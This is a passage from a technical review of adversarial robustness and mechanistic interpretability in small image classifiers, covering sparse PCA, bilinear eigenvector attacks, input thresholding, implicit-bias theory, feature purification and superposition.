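If the sum of absolute weights determines the damage, a network that uses fewer pixels might be harder to attack. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) tests this idea with principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image by its position along a few directions in which the training images vary most. Ordinary PCA directions put some weight on almost every pixel. A sparse version keeps about 5% of the weights in each direction, or about 39 of the 784 pixels on MNIST.

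Write $W$ for the matrix of directions and $u$ for the weights of a linear classifier that reads them. The combination is still linear in the pixels, with weight vector $W^\top u$. The calculation above then gives an exact certificate, meaning a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the answer:

$$\varepsilon^\star(x) = \frac{y\,(u^\top W x + b)}{\lVert W^\top u \rVert_1}, \qquad y = \pm 1 .$$

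The numerator is the margin, the amount by which the clean image is on the correct side. Steunou and colleagues argue that sparse directions raise the certified budget by shrinking the denominator.

In their experiments, a small ReLU network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons classified images from their projections onto 100 to 200 directions, found by either ordinary or sparse PCA. On MNIST under FGSM with ε = 0.1, accuracy fell below 80% with ordinary PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. They repeated the comparison on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and frogs. Accuracy was lower overall, but it fell more slowly with sparse PCA under gradient attacks. Sparse PCA had only a slight advantage under the Square Attack, which repeatedly changes random squares of the image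 and uses only the network's outputs.

So changing the first layer changed the vulnerability, which is the kind of intervention an explanation needs. It is less clear whether this happened for the reason the theory gives. Directions have length one in both methods, so the absolute weights of a single direction with 39 non-zero weights sum to at most √39 ≈ 6.2, compared with up to 28 for a dense one. But 100 such directions contain about 3,900 non-zero weights for 784 pixels, so a classifier that combines them can still depend on every pixel. Steunou and colleagues report accuracy under attack but not $\lVert W^\top u \rVert_1$ in trained classifiers, and the exact certificate doesn't cover the ReLU networks they attacked. The gain is also smaller than that from adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues used to keep high accuracy on MNIST even at ε = 0.3.

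### Bilinear networks

Between a linear classifier and a ReLU network there is a kind of network that is nonlinear but still simple enough to analyse from its weights. A bilinear layer multiplies the input by two weight matrices and then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx).$$

Neuron $a$ therefore computes $(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x)$, where $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the $a$-th rows of the matrices. The logit of class $c$ adds up the neurons with output weights $p_{ca}$:

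$$f_c(x) = \sum_a p_{ca}\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top Q_c\, x, \qquad Q_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a p_{ca}\,(w_a v_a^\top + v_a w_a^\top).$$

$Q_c$ has one entry for each pair of inputs, which gives the weight of their product. It can be made symmetric without changing any logit, because input 3 times input 7 equals input 7 times input 3. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $q_i$ at right angles to each other, so that

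$$f_c(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2 .$$

Each eigenvector is a pattern. The network measures how well the input matches it, squares the result, and adds it to the logit if $\lambda_i$ is positive or subtracts it if $\lambda_i$ is negative. For example, a neuron that multiplies two pixels computes

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 - x_2)^2 .$$

One pattern responds to the sum of the two pixels and the other subtracts their difference, so the total is large when both pixels are bright and zero when only one is.

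In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues applied this to MNIST networks with a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer. Because the embedding is linear, they could turn each eigenvector back into a picture. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but tend to detect strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

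A picture of one eigenvector can still mislead. In the earlier paper, the strongest positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most to images of 4s. The network still classifies the 4s correctly, probably because a strong negative eigenvector detects their horizontal bar and cancels the effect. One eigenvector can also represent two things, because squaring gives the same result for an input that matches the pattern and one that matches its negative. Some eigenvectors for the digit 1 respond in this way to 1s that slant in different directions.

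### Attacks built from eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues then used the eigenvectors to build what they call adversarial masks, fixed patterns that they add to any image to make the network output a chosen digit. To make the network answer "3", the obvious choice is to add an eigenvector of the digit 3. But eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so this would also raise the logits of other digits. They therefore took a set of strong positive eigenvectors and calculated, with a pseudoinverse, a mask $m_i$ that satisfies

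$$q_i^\top m_i = 1, \qquad q_j^\top m_i = 0 \ \text{ for } j \neq i .$$

If the image has inner product $r$ with eigenvector $i$, adding $s$ times the mask changes that eigenvector's contribution from $\lambda_i r^2$ to $\lambda_i (r+s)^2$ and leaves the contributions of the others in the set unchanged. The calculation uses only the weights, with no training images, loss gradients or forward passes.

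The eigenvector for 3 resembles a 3, but the mask does not. Pearce and colleagues compared the mask with a control that has the same values in random positions, so any difference in their effects comes from the pattern. The real masks reduced accuracy considerably more than the shuffled ones and made the network misclassify more images as the chosen digit, even though training had included random noise. Pearce and colleagues plot these effects but report no success rates.

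They also attacked a network trained without noise. Its eigenvectors had large values at the outer edge of the image, where pixels are almost always black and the network had overfitted to a few unusual digits. They could see this fault in the weights and used it to construct a mask by hand that changed only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of the images.

Neither experiment shows that PGD exploits the same eigenvectors. A mask is the same for every image, while PGD adjusts its perturbation to each one and usually needs smaller changes. To connect the two, one could take the perturbations that PGD finds and measure how much of the change in the logits comes from each eigenvector. The bilinear form makes this possible without approximation. For a correct class $y$ and a target class $t$, let $D = Q_t - Q_y$. The difference between the two logits then changes by exactly

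$$2\,x^\top D\,\delta + \delta^\top D\,\delta .$$

The first term is the linear explanation with the weight vector $2Dx$, which differs from image to image. The second term is the correction that the linear explanation leaves out.

A ReLU network has no such formula that holds for all images. It is linear for a fixed set of active neurons, but a perturbation can turn neurons on or off, which changes the linear function. A hidden layer of 200 ReLUs has up to $2^{200}$ combinations of active neurons, so there is no single matrix for each class to decompose in advance. SAEs can describe a ReLU network's activations, but they require a dataset and reconstruct the activations imperfectly, whereas the eigenvectors together reproduce the bilinear layer exactly.

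This advantage shrinks with depth. *Weight-based Decomposition* extends the method to two bilinear layers by treating each second-layer eigenvector as an output of the first layer and decomposing it too. The number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 300 dimensions, two layers give up to 300 × 300 = 90,000 for each digit, though most have little influence. For deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues start from directions found by SAEs, which makes the analysis depend on data again. Their image experiments are limited to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

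### A robust network that thresholds its pixels

The weights can also show why an attack fails. Mądry and colleagues were surprised at how robust their adversarially trained MNIST network was and inspected its parameters. They found that its first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, so it ignores small changes in brightness.

It is easy to see why this works on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black (0) or white (1). With a budget of 0.3, an attacked black pixel is at most 0.3 and an attacked white pixel at least 0.7. Any function that is constant below 0.3 and constant above 0.7 removes the whole perturbation from these pixels. Two ReLUs are enough to build one:

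$$2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.3) - 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.7).$$

This is 0 for every value up to 0.3, rises to 1 at 0.7, and stays there. The later layers then receive the clean digit, except at the edges of strokes, where some pixels are grey.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, tested how much of the robustness simple thresholding could provide. They trained a convolutional network on images with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1, without adversarial training, and compared it with an ordinary network and with the network of Mądry and colleagues. They ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. The medians below are the perturbation sizes at which half the images are misclassified.

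| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 (ℓ∞) | Median ℓ∞ perturbation | Median ℓ2 perturbation | Median number of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |

Rounding alone raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 64% and gave the same median ℓ∞ perturbation as adversarial training. Schott and colleagues saw a similar effect in a very different classifier, which has a generative model for each digit and chooses the one that best explains the image. Its accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3 was 8% without rounding and 77% in a version that rounded the pixels and slightly rescaled the class scores. At ε = 0.3, adversarial training still did better than rounding in the convolutional network, so the network of Mądry and colleagues probably learned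 more than thresholding. Part of the difference depends on the choice of budget, because that network was trained for exactly 0.3 and its accuracy drops sharply just above it.

Thresholding also implies that the protection should fail when an attacker changes a few pixels by more than half the range, because those pixels cross the threshold and the later layers receive a different digit. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is enough to move nine pixels by 0.5 each, since √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. Consistent with this, the table shows that neither rounding nor adversarial training helps much under the ℓ2 norm, and that fooling the network of Mądry and colleagues takes fewer changed pixels than fooling the ordinary one.

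Mądry and colleagues had measured much better ℓ2 robustness, and thresholding may explain that too. Where a function is constant, its gradient is zero, so it gives a gradient attack no information about how far away the threshold is. An iterative gradient attack on their network found a median ℓ2 perturbation of 4.8, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions, found one of 1.4.

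Pixel values in a photograph spread over the whole range, so there is no empty region in which to put the threshold. If a CIFAR-10 network rounded each of its 3,072 colour values to 0 or 255 at a threshold of 128, and the values were evenly distributed, about 6% of them would be within 8 of the threshold. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 could flip nearly 200 values from one extreme to the other. Rounding would also destroy most of the picture's shading. More thresholds would preserve more of the shading, but more values would then lie close to a threshold. Thresholding is one of the best-supported mechanistic accounts of robustness in a small network, but it depends on a gap in MNIST's pixel values that natural images lack.

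### Reverse-engineering an ordinary convolutional network

Linear and bilinear networks are unusually easy to analyse, and thresholding involves only a first layer. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a challenge that shows how far people could get with a whole convolutional network. He trained a small one to sort MNIST digits into two secret classes instead of the usual ten. Participants had to find the rule he had used to label the images, as he explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. He gave them the network, its test accuracy of 95.58%, the unlabelled images, a picture of a 1, and the hint that the rule was simple.

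In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) started with the 200 neurons of the last hidden layer. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with PCA and found that the images formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the two arms. They then generated the picture that most strongly activates each neuron. Many of these pictures looked like the 1 in the hint, and many others looked like its negative, a black 1 on white. They counted 48 neurons that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing useful.

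This suggested the following rule. A uniform grey is subtracted from the target 1, the result is multiplied pixel by pixel with the image, and the products are added up. If the sum is between −17,305 and −7,762, the image belongs to class 0. Otherwise it belongs to class 1, with a higher sum meaning that the image resembles the 1 and a lower sum that it resembles the negative. The rule matched the network's answers on 96.2% of the images, and Casper confirmed that it was correct.

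Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested the neurons' roles by changing their activations. Setting the detectors of the negative to their lowest activation reduced the network to chance on images that resemble the negative but hardly affected its accuracy on those that resemble the 1. Switching off the other group had the opposite effect. Their strictest test, causal scrubbing, replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on a different image, one that should make no important difference under the proposed explanation. If the explanation is complete, all of the network's answers should stay the same, and about 93% to 94% of them did.

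This explanation is thorough by the standards of the field, but it covers only the last hidden layer and the output. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not work out how the convolutional layers compute the detectors from the pixels, and they did not attack the network. Their rule still implies an attack, because the sum is a linear score that an attacker can lower by brightening the pixels outside the target 1. On the scale of the thresholds, where white counts as 255, brightening all the dark pixels there by a tenth of the range would lower the sum by roughly 8,000. The band for class 0 is only about 9,500 wide, so most class 0 images should change class. If the network changed its answer at much smaller perturbations, or in response to a different pattern, the rule would correctly describe its behaviour on handwritten digits but not on images close to them. Agreement on 96.2% of natural images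 cannot settle this, since adversarial examples are unlike any of those images.

Pearce and colleagues later returned to the task. Their method does not work on Casper's original network, so they trained a bilinear network with the same labelling rule and decomposed the difference between its two logits. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target 1. The eigenvector's contribution depends on the square of an image's similarity to it, so the contribution is large for images that match either the 1 or its negative. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had needed several methods, the dataset and a hint to find this rule. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues reflected overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation. However, the task suits the architecture unusually well, because "similar to the target or to its negative" is close to the square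 of a similarity.

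## Why does ordinary training leave a network open to attack, and what does adversarial training change inside it?

The weights of a small network can show how an attack works, but not how training arrived at those weights. Often another set of weights would fit the training images just as well and resist attack. Several mathematical studies ask why gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of the loss that trains nearly all networks, arrives at a fragile solution instead. Most of them consider two classes and a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs:

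$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^\top x + b_j).$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight vector of neuron $j$, $b_j$ its bias and $v_j$ its output weight. The network predicts the positive or negative class according to the sign of $f(x)$.

### One neuron for several clusters

Suppose each class consists of several kinds of image, such as cats, dogs and frogs in one class and ships, cars and trucks in the other, and each kind forms a cluster. Take eight clusters, four in each class, each centred at distance 10 from the origin along its own axis.

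Two neurons are enough to classify them. The first has weight 0.1 on each of the four positive axes, so it points towards the average of the positive centres. The second does the same for the negative class, and the network's score is the first neuron's output minus the second's. At any positive centre the first neuron outputs 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the second outputs 0, so the score is 1. An attacker can lower the image by $t$ along every positive axis and raise it by $t$ along every negative one. The first output then falls by 4 × 0.1$t$ and the second rises by the same amount, so the score becomes 1 − 0.8$t$. The score reaches zero at $t$ = 1.25, where the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 1.25 × √8 ≈ 3.5.

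A second network gives each cluster its own neuron, with weight 0.2 on that cluster's axis and a bias of −1. Each neuron outputs 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 at its own cluster's centre. At every other centre its input is −1, so it stays off. To make the score negative, the attacker has to move the image by 5 along its own cluster's axis, which switches that neuron off, and by slightly more than 5 along a negative cluster's axis, which switches another neuron on. The total distance is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. This is half the distance between the two centres, so no classifier could withstand larger changes at both.

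The gap widens as the number of clusters grows, because the averaging neurons respond to every cluster's axis and the attacker can shift the input slightly along all of them.

| Number of clusters | Smallest perturbation, one neuron per class | Smallest perturbation, one neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

### Why training arrives at the fragile solution

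Both networks classify every centre correctly with the same score, so the training images alone don't decide between them. But gradient descent does not pick at random among the solutions that fit. With the usual loss functions, the weights keep growing after every training image is right, and their direction approaches a solution of

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{for every training image},$$

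or at least a point that meets the first-order conditions for one. Roughly, training looks for the smallest weights that still give every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Nothing in the loss states this preference, which is why researchers call it an implicit bias.

For a linear classifier, the bias towards small weights helps. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, so for a given score, smaller weights mean more robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that a hidden layer can reverse this. Suppose we take the network with one neuron per cluster, halve each weight to 0.1 and remove the bias terms. Each neuron still gives 0.1 × 10 = 1 at its own centre, and the smaller weights make this the better network by the criterion above. However,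 each neuron's input at every other centre is now 0 instead of −1, which leaves no safety gap, so a slight push towards the negative clusters switches on all the negative neurons at once.

In their version of the example, there are $d$ training images in $d$ dimensions, each on its own axis at distance $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. The network with biases withstands any perturbation shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2$, while the one without them fails at length $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$, however large $d$ is. With 784 dimensions, as in MNIST, the two lengths are 14 and 2.8.

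Vardi and colleagues prove that every network satisfying the first-order conditions is fragile in this way, whatever its width. The proof requires training images that are nearly at right angles to each other and not too numerous: about $d/3$ if the angles are exact, but only about $\sqrt{d}$ if the images point in random directions. A single perturbation, with its sign depending on the class, then changes the network's answer on all of them. It is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the training images weighted by their labels, and is much like the perturbation that Kumano and colleagues derived. Since it depends only on the data, it also fools every other network of this kind trained on the same images, which gives a simple explanation of transfer. In experiments on random points with random labels, the same perturbation still worked with as many as $d^{1.5}$ training examples,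 and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

This theorem covers only the images the network trained on. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend it to new images and to large training sets, on data with $k$ clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles. They prove that the trained network classifies new images well, but that a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips almost all of them. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length $\sqrt{d}/8$. If the clusters are tight, simply copying the label of the nearest training image would withstand perturbations of the same order, making it far more robust than the trained network. The classes in this data are well separated and the network isn't overfitting, so its fragility comes from the same implicit bias that makes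 it generalise.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, prove that when gradient descent starts from small random weights, after a limited number of steps the weight vector of every positive neuron is close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative class. This is the two-neuron network of the example, with many copies of each neuron. The labels only distinguish positive from negative, so training pushes each positive neuron towards every positive cluster in the same way, and nothing makes it specialise in one. The proof assumes that the centres are exactly at right angles, fixes the output weights, and requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. The requirement on dimensions is probably stricter than necessary, since they saw the same averaging in a simulation with only 10 clusters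 in 3,072 dimensions.

### Finer labels

If coarse labels cause the averaging, more detailed labels should reduce it, and Li, Pan and colleagues prove that they do for their clustered data. When a network is trained to predict the cluster and its predictions are then merged into two classes, its neurons each align with one cluster centre, and the network is as robust as the data allow. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a fragile network that classifies every cluster correctly, so detailed labels alone do not guarantee robustness, but gradient descent does not find that network.

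They then trained ResNet18s on MNIST and CIFAR-10, either with all ten class labels or with the classes merged into two groups (odd and even digits, for example). Both kinds of network were tested on the two-group task under ℓ2 PGD attacks, and those trained with ten labels had higher robust accuracy on both datasets. Since the images and architecture were the same, the labels must account for the difference. But coarse labels cannot be the main cause of vulnerability in practice, because ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on all ten labels and still fail under attack. The theory could still hold if a class such as "dog" contains clusters that no label distinguishes, as it may, but it would then be hard to test.

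### Weights concentrated in a few directions

In a feature-averaging network, every weight vector points in one of two directions, which makes the first layer easy to compress. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) study compressibility more generally in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*. They call a list of numbers compressible if its few largest entries account for nearly all of its total magnitude. A layer has neuron compressibility if a few rows of its weight matrix dominate, so that an engineer could delete the other neurons. It has spectral compressibility if a few of the matrix's singular values dominate. Each singular value measures how much the matrix stretches inputs along one of a set of perpendicular directions.

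A layer can amplify a perturbation more when its overall weight size is concentrated in a few singular values. A layer with 100 singular values of 1 and a layer with a single singular value of 10 have the same overall weight size, measured as the square root of the sum of squared weights. But the first never lengthens a perturbation, while the second can make one ten times longer. In the example with 100 clusters, the largest singular value of the first layer is 0.71 for the averaging network and 0.2 for the network with one neuron per cluster. Barsbey and colleagues use this relationship to derive an upper limit on how far a perturbation of a given size can move a network's internal representation. Neuron compressibility raises the limit for ℓ∞ perturbations, and spectral compressibility raises it for ℓ2 perturbations.

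The theorem's upper limit can be high even for a robust network, so it does not prove that compressible networks are vulnerable. The evidence for that has to come from experiments. Barsbey and colleagues made networks more compressible in several ways and report that this made them less robust, that attacks did exploit the sensitive directions, and that the loss of robustness persisted under adversarial training. According to them, it does not matter whether the compressibility comes from regularisation, the architecture or training itself.

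### A faint mixture in every neuron

Photographs do not form tidy clusters at right angles. They combine parts, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, use a data model that reflects this. Each image is the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \xi, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} w^\star_j z_j\Big).$$

$M_j$ is a pattern, $z_j$ is the amount of it in the image, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $s$ of the $d$ amounts are nonzero. The weight $w^\star_j$ is how strongly pattern $j$ counts towards the positive class, and these weights are all roughly the same size. The patterns are orthogonal, and there are only as many of them as dimensions, so the network does not need superposition to represent them. Any vulnerability must therefore have another cause.

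For images of length about 1, a perturbation of length on the order of 1/√$d$ is enough to change the answer of a linear classifier that adds up all $d$ readings. A network that reads each pattern separately and discards weak readings can withstand perturbations of length up to almost 1/√$s$. The robust MNIST network does the same with single pixels instead of whole patterns. If there are $d$ = 10,000 patterns and $s$ = 25 of them appear in each image, the two limits are 0.01 and 0.2, ignoring constant factors.

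Ordinary training gets most of the way to the robust network. At the start, some neurons happen to be slightly better aligned with one pattern than with the others, and gradient descent amplifies this lead until the neuron mostly detects that pattern. But each step also adds something else. When an image $x$ with label $y$ activates a neuron, the step moves the neuron's weights by a positive multiple of $yx$. Measured along the direction $\sum_j w^\star_j M_j$, and leaving out the noise, this movement is proportional to

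$$y \sum_j w^\star_j z_j = \Big|\sum_j w^\star_j z_j\Big| \ge 0.$$

It can never be negative, because $y$ is by definition the sign of that sum. So the direction builds up in every neuron, image after image. The weights of a typical neuron that has settled on pattern $j$ end up close to a multiple of

$$M_j + c\,\frac{s}{d} \sum_{i \neq j} w^\star_i M_i ,$$

where $c$ is neither very large nor very small. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture, since it contains a tiny amount of every other pattern.

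The mixture has almost no effect on natural images. With $d$ = 10,000, $s$ = 25 and $c$ = 1, it contains 0.0025 of each pattern. A natural image of length 1 contains 25 patterns at a strength of about 0.2. Some count for one class and some for the other, so their contributions largely cancel, and the mixture adds about 0.0025 × 0.2 × √25 = 0.0025 to the neuron's input. A perturbation of length 1 that follows the mixture adds 0.0025 × √10,000 = 0.25, a hundred times as much. Even at length 0.1, the perturbation adds ten times as much as the image does through the mixture, and it acts on all the neurons together. The perturbation depends on $w^\star$ and the dictionary but not on the random starting weights, so it also fools other networks trained on the same kind of data.

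More data or longer training would not remove the mixture, because natural images barely activate it and so produce no gradient that would reduce it. Attacked images do produce such a gradient, because the mixture causes errors on them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training, started from a normally trained network, makes the network robust while changing only a vanishing share of the total squared weight. In this process, which they call feature purification, the neurons keep the patterns they had already learned and lose the faint mixture added to them. When adversarial training starts from random weights instead, they expect it to prevent the mixture from forming.

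In this account, the robust network has nearly the same features as the ordinarily trained one, and the fragile part of each feature is not a separate detector that training could switch off. Ilyas and colleagues instead hold that a robust model relies on different features.

### What the proof assumes

The proof depends heavily on its setup. Allen-Zhu and Li fix the output weights, arrange the neurons in symmetric pairs, add noise to the neurons' inputs, and raise the biases on a set schedule instead of training them. They also assume that the patterns appear independently of each other, unlike the parts of a real object. The most important assumption is that all $d$ patterns count about equally towards the label. If only a few patterns mattered, the direction that builds up would contain only those few and would no longer be dense. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that ordinary training gives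 the best possible robustness on some simpler data, so the explanation depends on the structure of the images as much as on gradient descent.

The proven benefit is also modest. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ordinary training fails at a budget of about $1/s^{2}$, and adversarial training protects up to about $1/s^{1.75}$, which is larger by a factor of $s^{0.25}$, or a little over 2 when $s$ is 25. In this model, training against a one-step gradient attack protects against every perturbation of the same size. FGSM training does not give real networks this protection at large budgets, so they must have weaknesses that are missing from the model.

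### Evidence from CIFAR-10

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and with ResNets. They first checked whether starting adversarial training from a normally trained network reduced robust accuracy, and found that it did not. At ε = 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 46.0% robust accuracy from that starting point and 45.7% from random weights. Ordinary training alone gave 93.9% clean accuracy and 0% under attack.

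To see what changes within one layer, they trained a ResNet-34 adversarially, froze the layers below a chosen one, and reset that layer and all those above it to new random weights. They then trained these upper layers on clean images and afterwards on attacked ones. Robust accuracy was 0% after the clean stage, so robust early layers don't protect a network whose later layers are trained normally. After the adversarial stage it was above 42%. The researchers measured change by the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights at different stages, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. If purification occurs, the similarity should be high between the clean and robust weights, such as 0.8, and low between either of them and the random starting weights, such as 0.2. Most neurons fitted this pattern.

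That is weaker support than it appears. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 still differ by 63% of that length, which is too much to call a small impurity. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the adversarial stage as soon as accuracy had recovered, because further training may change individual neurons too much. Some of the similarity therefore comes from starting at the clean weights and stopping early. A comparison with networks trained adversarially from scratch would be fairer but is difficult, because it is unclear which neuron in one network corresponds to which in the other.

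If ordinary networks contain dense mixtures, perturbations that attack them should be dense too, meaning that they take many patterns to describe. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this more directly by using the weights of adversarially trained layers as a dictionary and measuring how few entries could rebuild an image or perturbation. Real images needed few entries, about 4% on average for AlexNet's first layer. Perturbations against ordinary networks needed many more entries than perturbations against robust networks, and the latter also looked more like real images. This agrees with the theory, but the dictionary comes from robust networks, so perhaps it would be expected to describe their perturbations with fewer entries.

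### Pictures from gradients

Neurons in robust models also look different when visualised. The simplest way to picture what a neuron detects is to start from a random image and repeatedly add the gradient of the neuron's activation. In the deeper layers of an ordinary network, this produces something close to noise. Allen-Zhu and Li took 2,000 such steps on adversarially trained ResNets and got recognisable shapes and textures with no further processing. In one ResNet layer, a neuron's picture showed a car mixed with other things before adversarial training and only a car afterwards.

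Purification explains this because the gradient follows the dense mixture as well as the main pattern, and the mixture means nothing to a person. It also fits the older observation that ordinary networks can produce meaningful pictures if researchers shift the image slightly between steps or suppress fine detail, which suggests that the recognisable pattern was already there under the noise. But any explanation in which ordinary networks respond to faint patterns and robust ones do not, including that of Ilyas and colleagues, would predict the same pictures. The pictures cannot show whether the faint part is a mixture of many known patterns or a useful pattern in its own right.

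Other studies, including the often-cited *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019), connect robustness with gradients, saliency maps and representations that match human perception better. But robust models aren't necessarily easier to reverse-engineer, because a readable gradient doesn't show how many parts of the network take part in the computation.

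### Simpler representations, but smaller circuits?

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured these two properties separately in GPT-2 Small. This is a language model with 124 million parameters, so the study is at best indirect evidence about image classifiers. Elimadi trained copies of the model further on the same billion tokens of text, one with ordinary training and the others with different kinds of adversarial training. The attacks were ten-step PGD perturbations of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model. An attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the main robust model and by 1.64 in the ordinary one.

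The test task is to finish a sentence such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave the ball to" with the right name. Both models could still do this, with 99.4% and 99.6% accuracy. By two measures, the robust model's representation was simpler. An SAE reconstructed its activations with 2.7% less error, and 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary model.

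To find the circuits, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 internal connections by their estimated effect on the answer. Elimadi kept the top-ranked connections at their normal values and gave all the others the values they have when the two names are swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the normal preference for the right name that remains. The table shows how many connections each model needed.

| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
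|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 95% faithfulness, the ordinary model needs about half of its connections and the robust model needs about 6%. At 70%, the ordinary model needs fewer than the robust model. The results up to 85% would suggest that adversarial training makes no difference to circuit size, although the SAE measures had already improved. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so equal results may hide moderate differences, but the gaps at 90% and 95% are too large for this to matter. These gaps appeared in every adversarially trained version, and again after training on a different text dataset.

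Only one task allows a fair comparison. On a second task, comparing years, the robust model did noticeably worse, so a smaller circuit could reflect a weaker ability. The circuits also describe how the model handles normal sentences, not how an attack changes its answer. The useful result for image classifiers is that SAE error and feature counts can't replace a measurement of the circuit, and that a circuit's size has to be reported with its level of faithfulness.

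Elimadi also found that the variation in activations was concentrated in fewer directions in more robust models. This is compatible with Barsbey and colleagues' claim that concentration makes a network fragile, because their claim is about weights. A layer's activations can vary in few directions on natural inputs even if its weights do not strongly stretch perturbations.

The conflict with feature purification is harder to resolve. According to Elimadi, earlier work attributed the drop in superposition under adversarial training to robust models representing fewer features, and most of the missing features were non-robust. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adversarial training cleans features without removing any. Both claims may still describe the same change. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the dense mixture points in nearly the same direction in every neuron. A method that identifies directions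 in a whole layer, such as an SAE, could therefore count the mixture as one non-robust feature, while a comparison of single neurons would find a small impurity in each.

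## How can superposition produce adversarial examples in a toy model?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the network has as many dimensions as patterns, so adversarial training can remove the faint mixture from each neuron without losing a pattern. Superposition causes a similar-looking fault that is harder to remove. Elhage and colleagues describe it using the weights that connect a toy network's input features to its first output. Without superposition, these weights are (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so the output depends only on its own feature. With superposition, they are more like (1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, …), because the feature directions cannot all be at right angles. More training data would not remove the small weights, since even the best possible network has them when features are sparse.

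### How an attacker uses interference

For feature directions $v_i$ of length one, the network's reading of feature $j$ is its own activation $a_j$ plus the interference $\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$. If an attacker changes each activation $a_i$ by $\delta_i$, the reading changes by $\delta_j + \sum_{i\neq j} \delta_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$. For perturbations of length ε, the largest possible change is

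$$\varepsilon \sqrt{1 + \sum_{i\neq j} (v_j^\top v_i)^2}\,.$$

The attacker reaches it by raising each feature that overlaps positively with $v_j$ and lowering each that overlaps negatively, in proportion to the size of the overlap.

Without superposition, the square root is 1. With more features than dimensions, no arrangement of the directions can keep it at 1 for every feature. The matrix of all inner products between $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, which add up to $n$. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared inner products. This sum is at least $n^2/m$, which it reaches when there are $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, all equal to $n/m$. Averaged over the $n$ features, the number under the square root is therefore at least $n/m$, the number of features per dimension.

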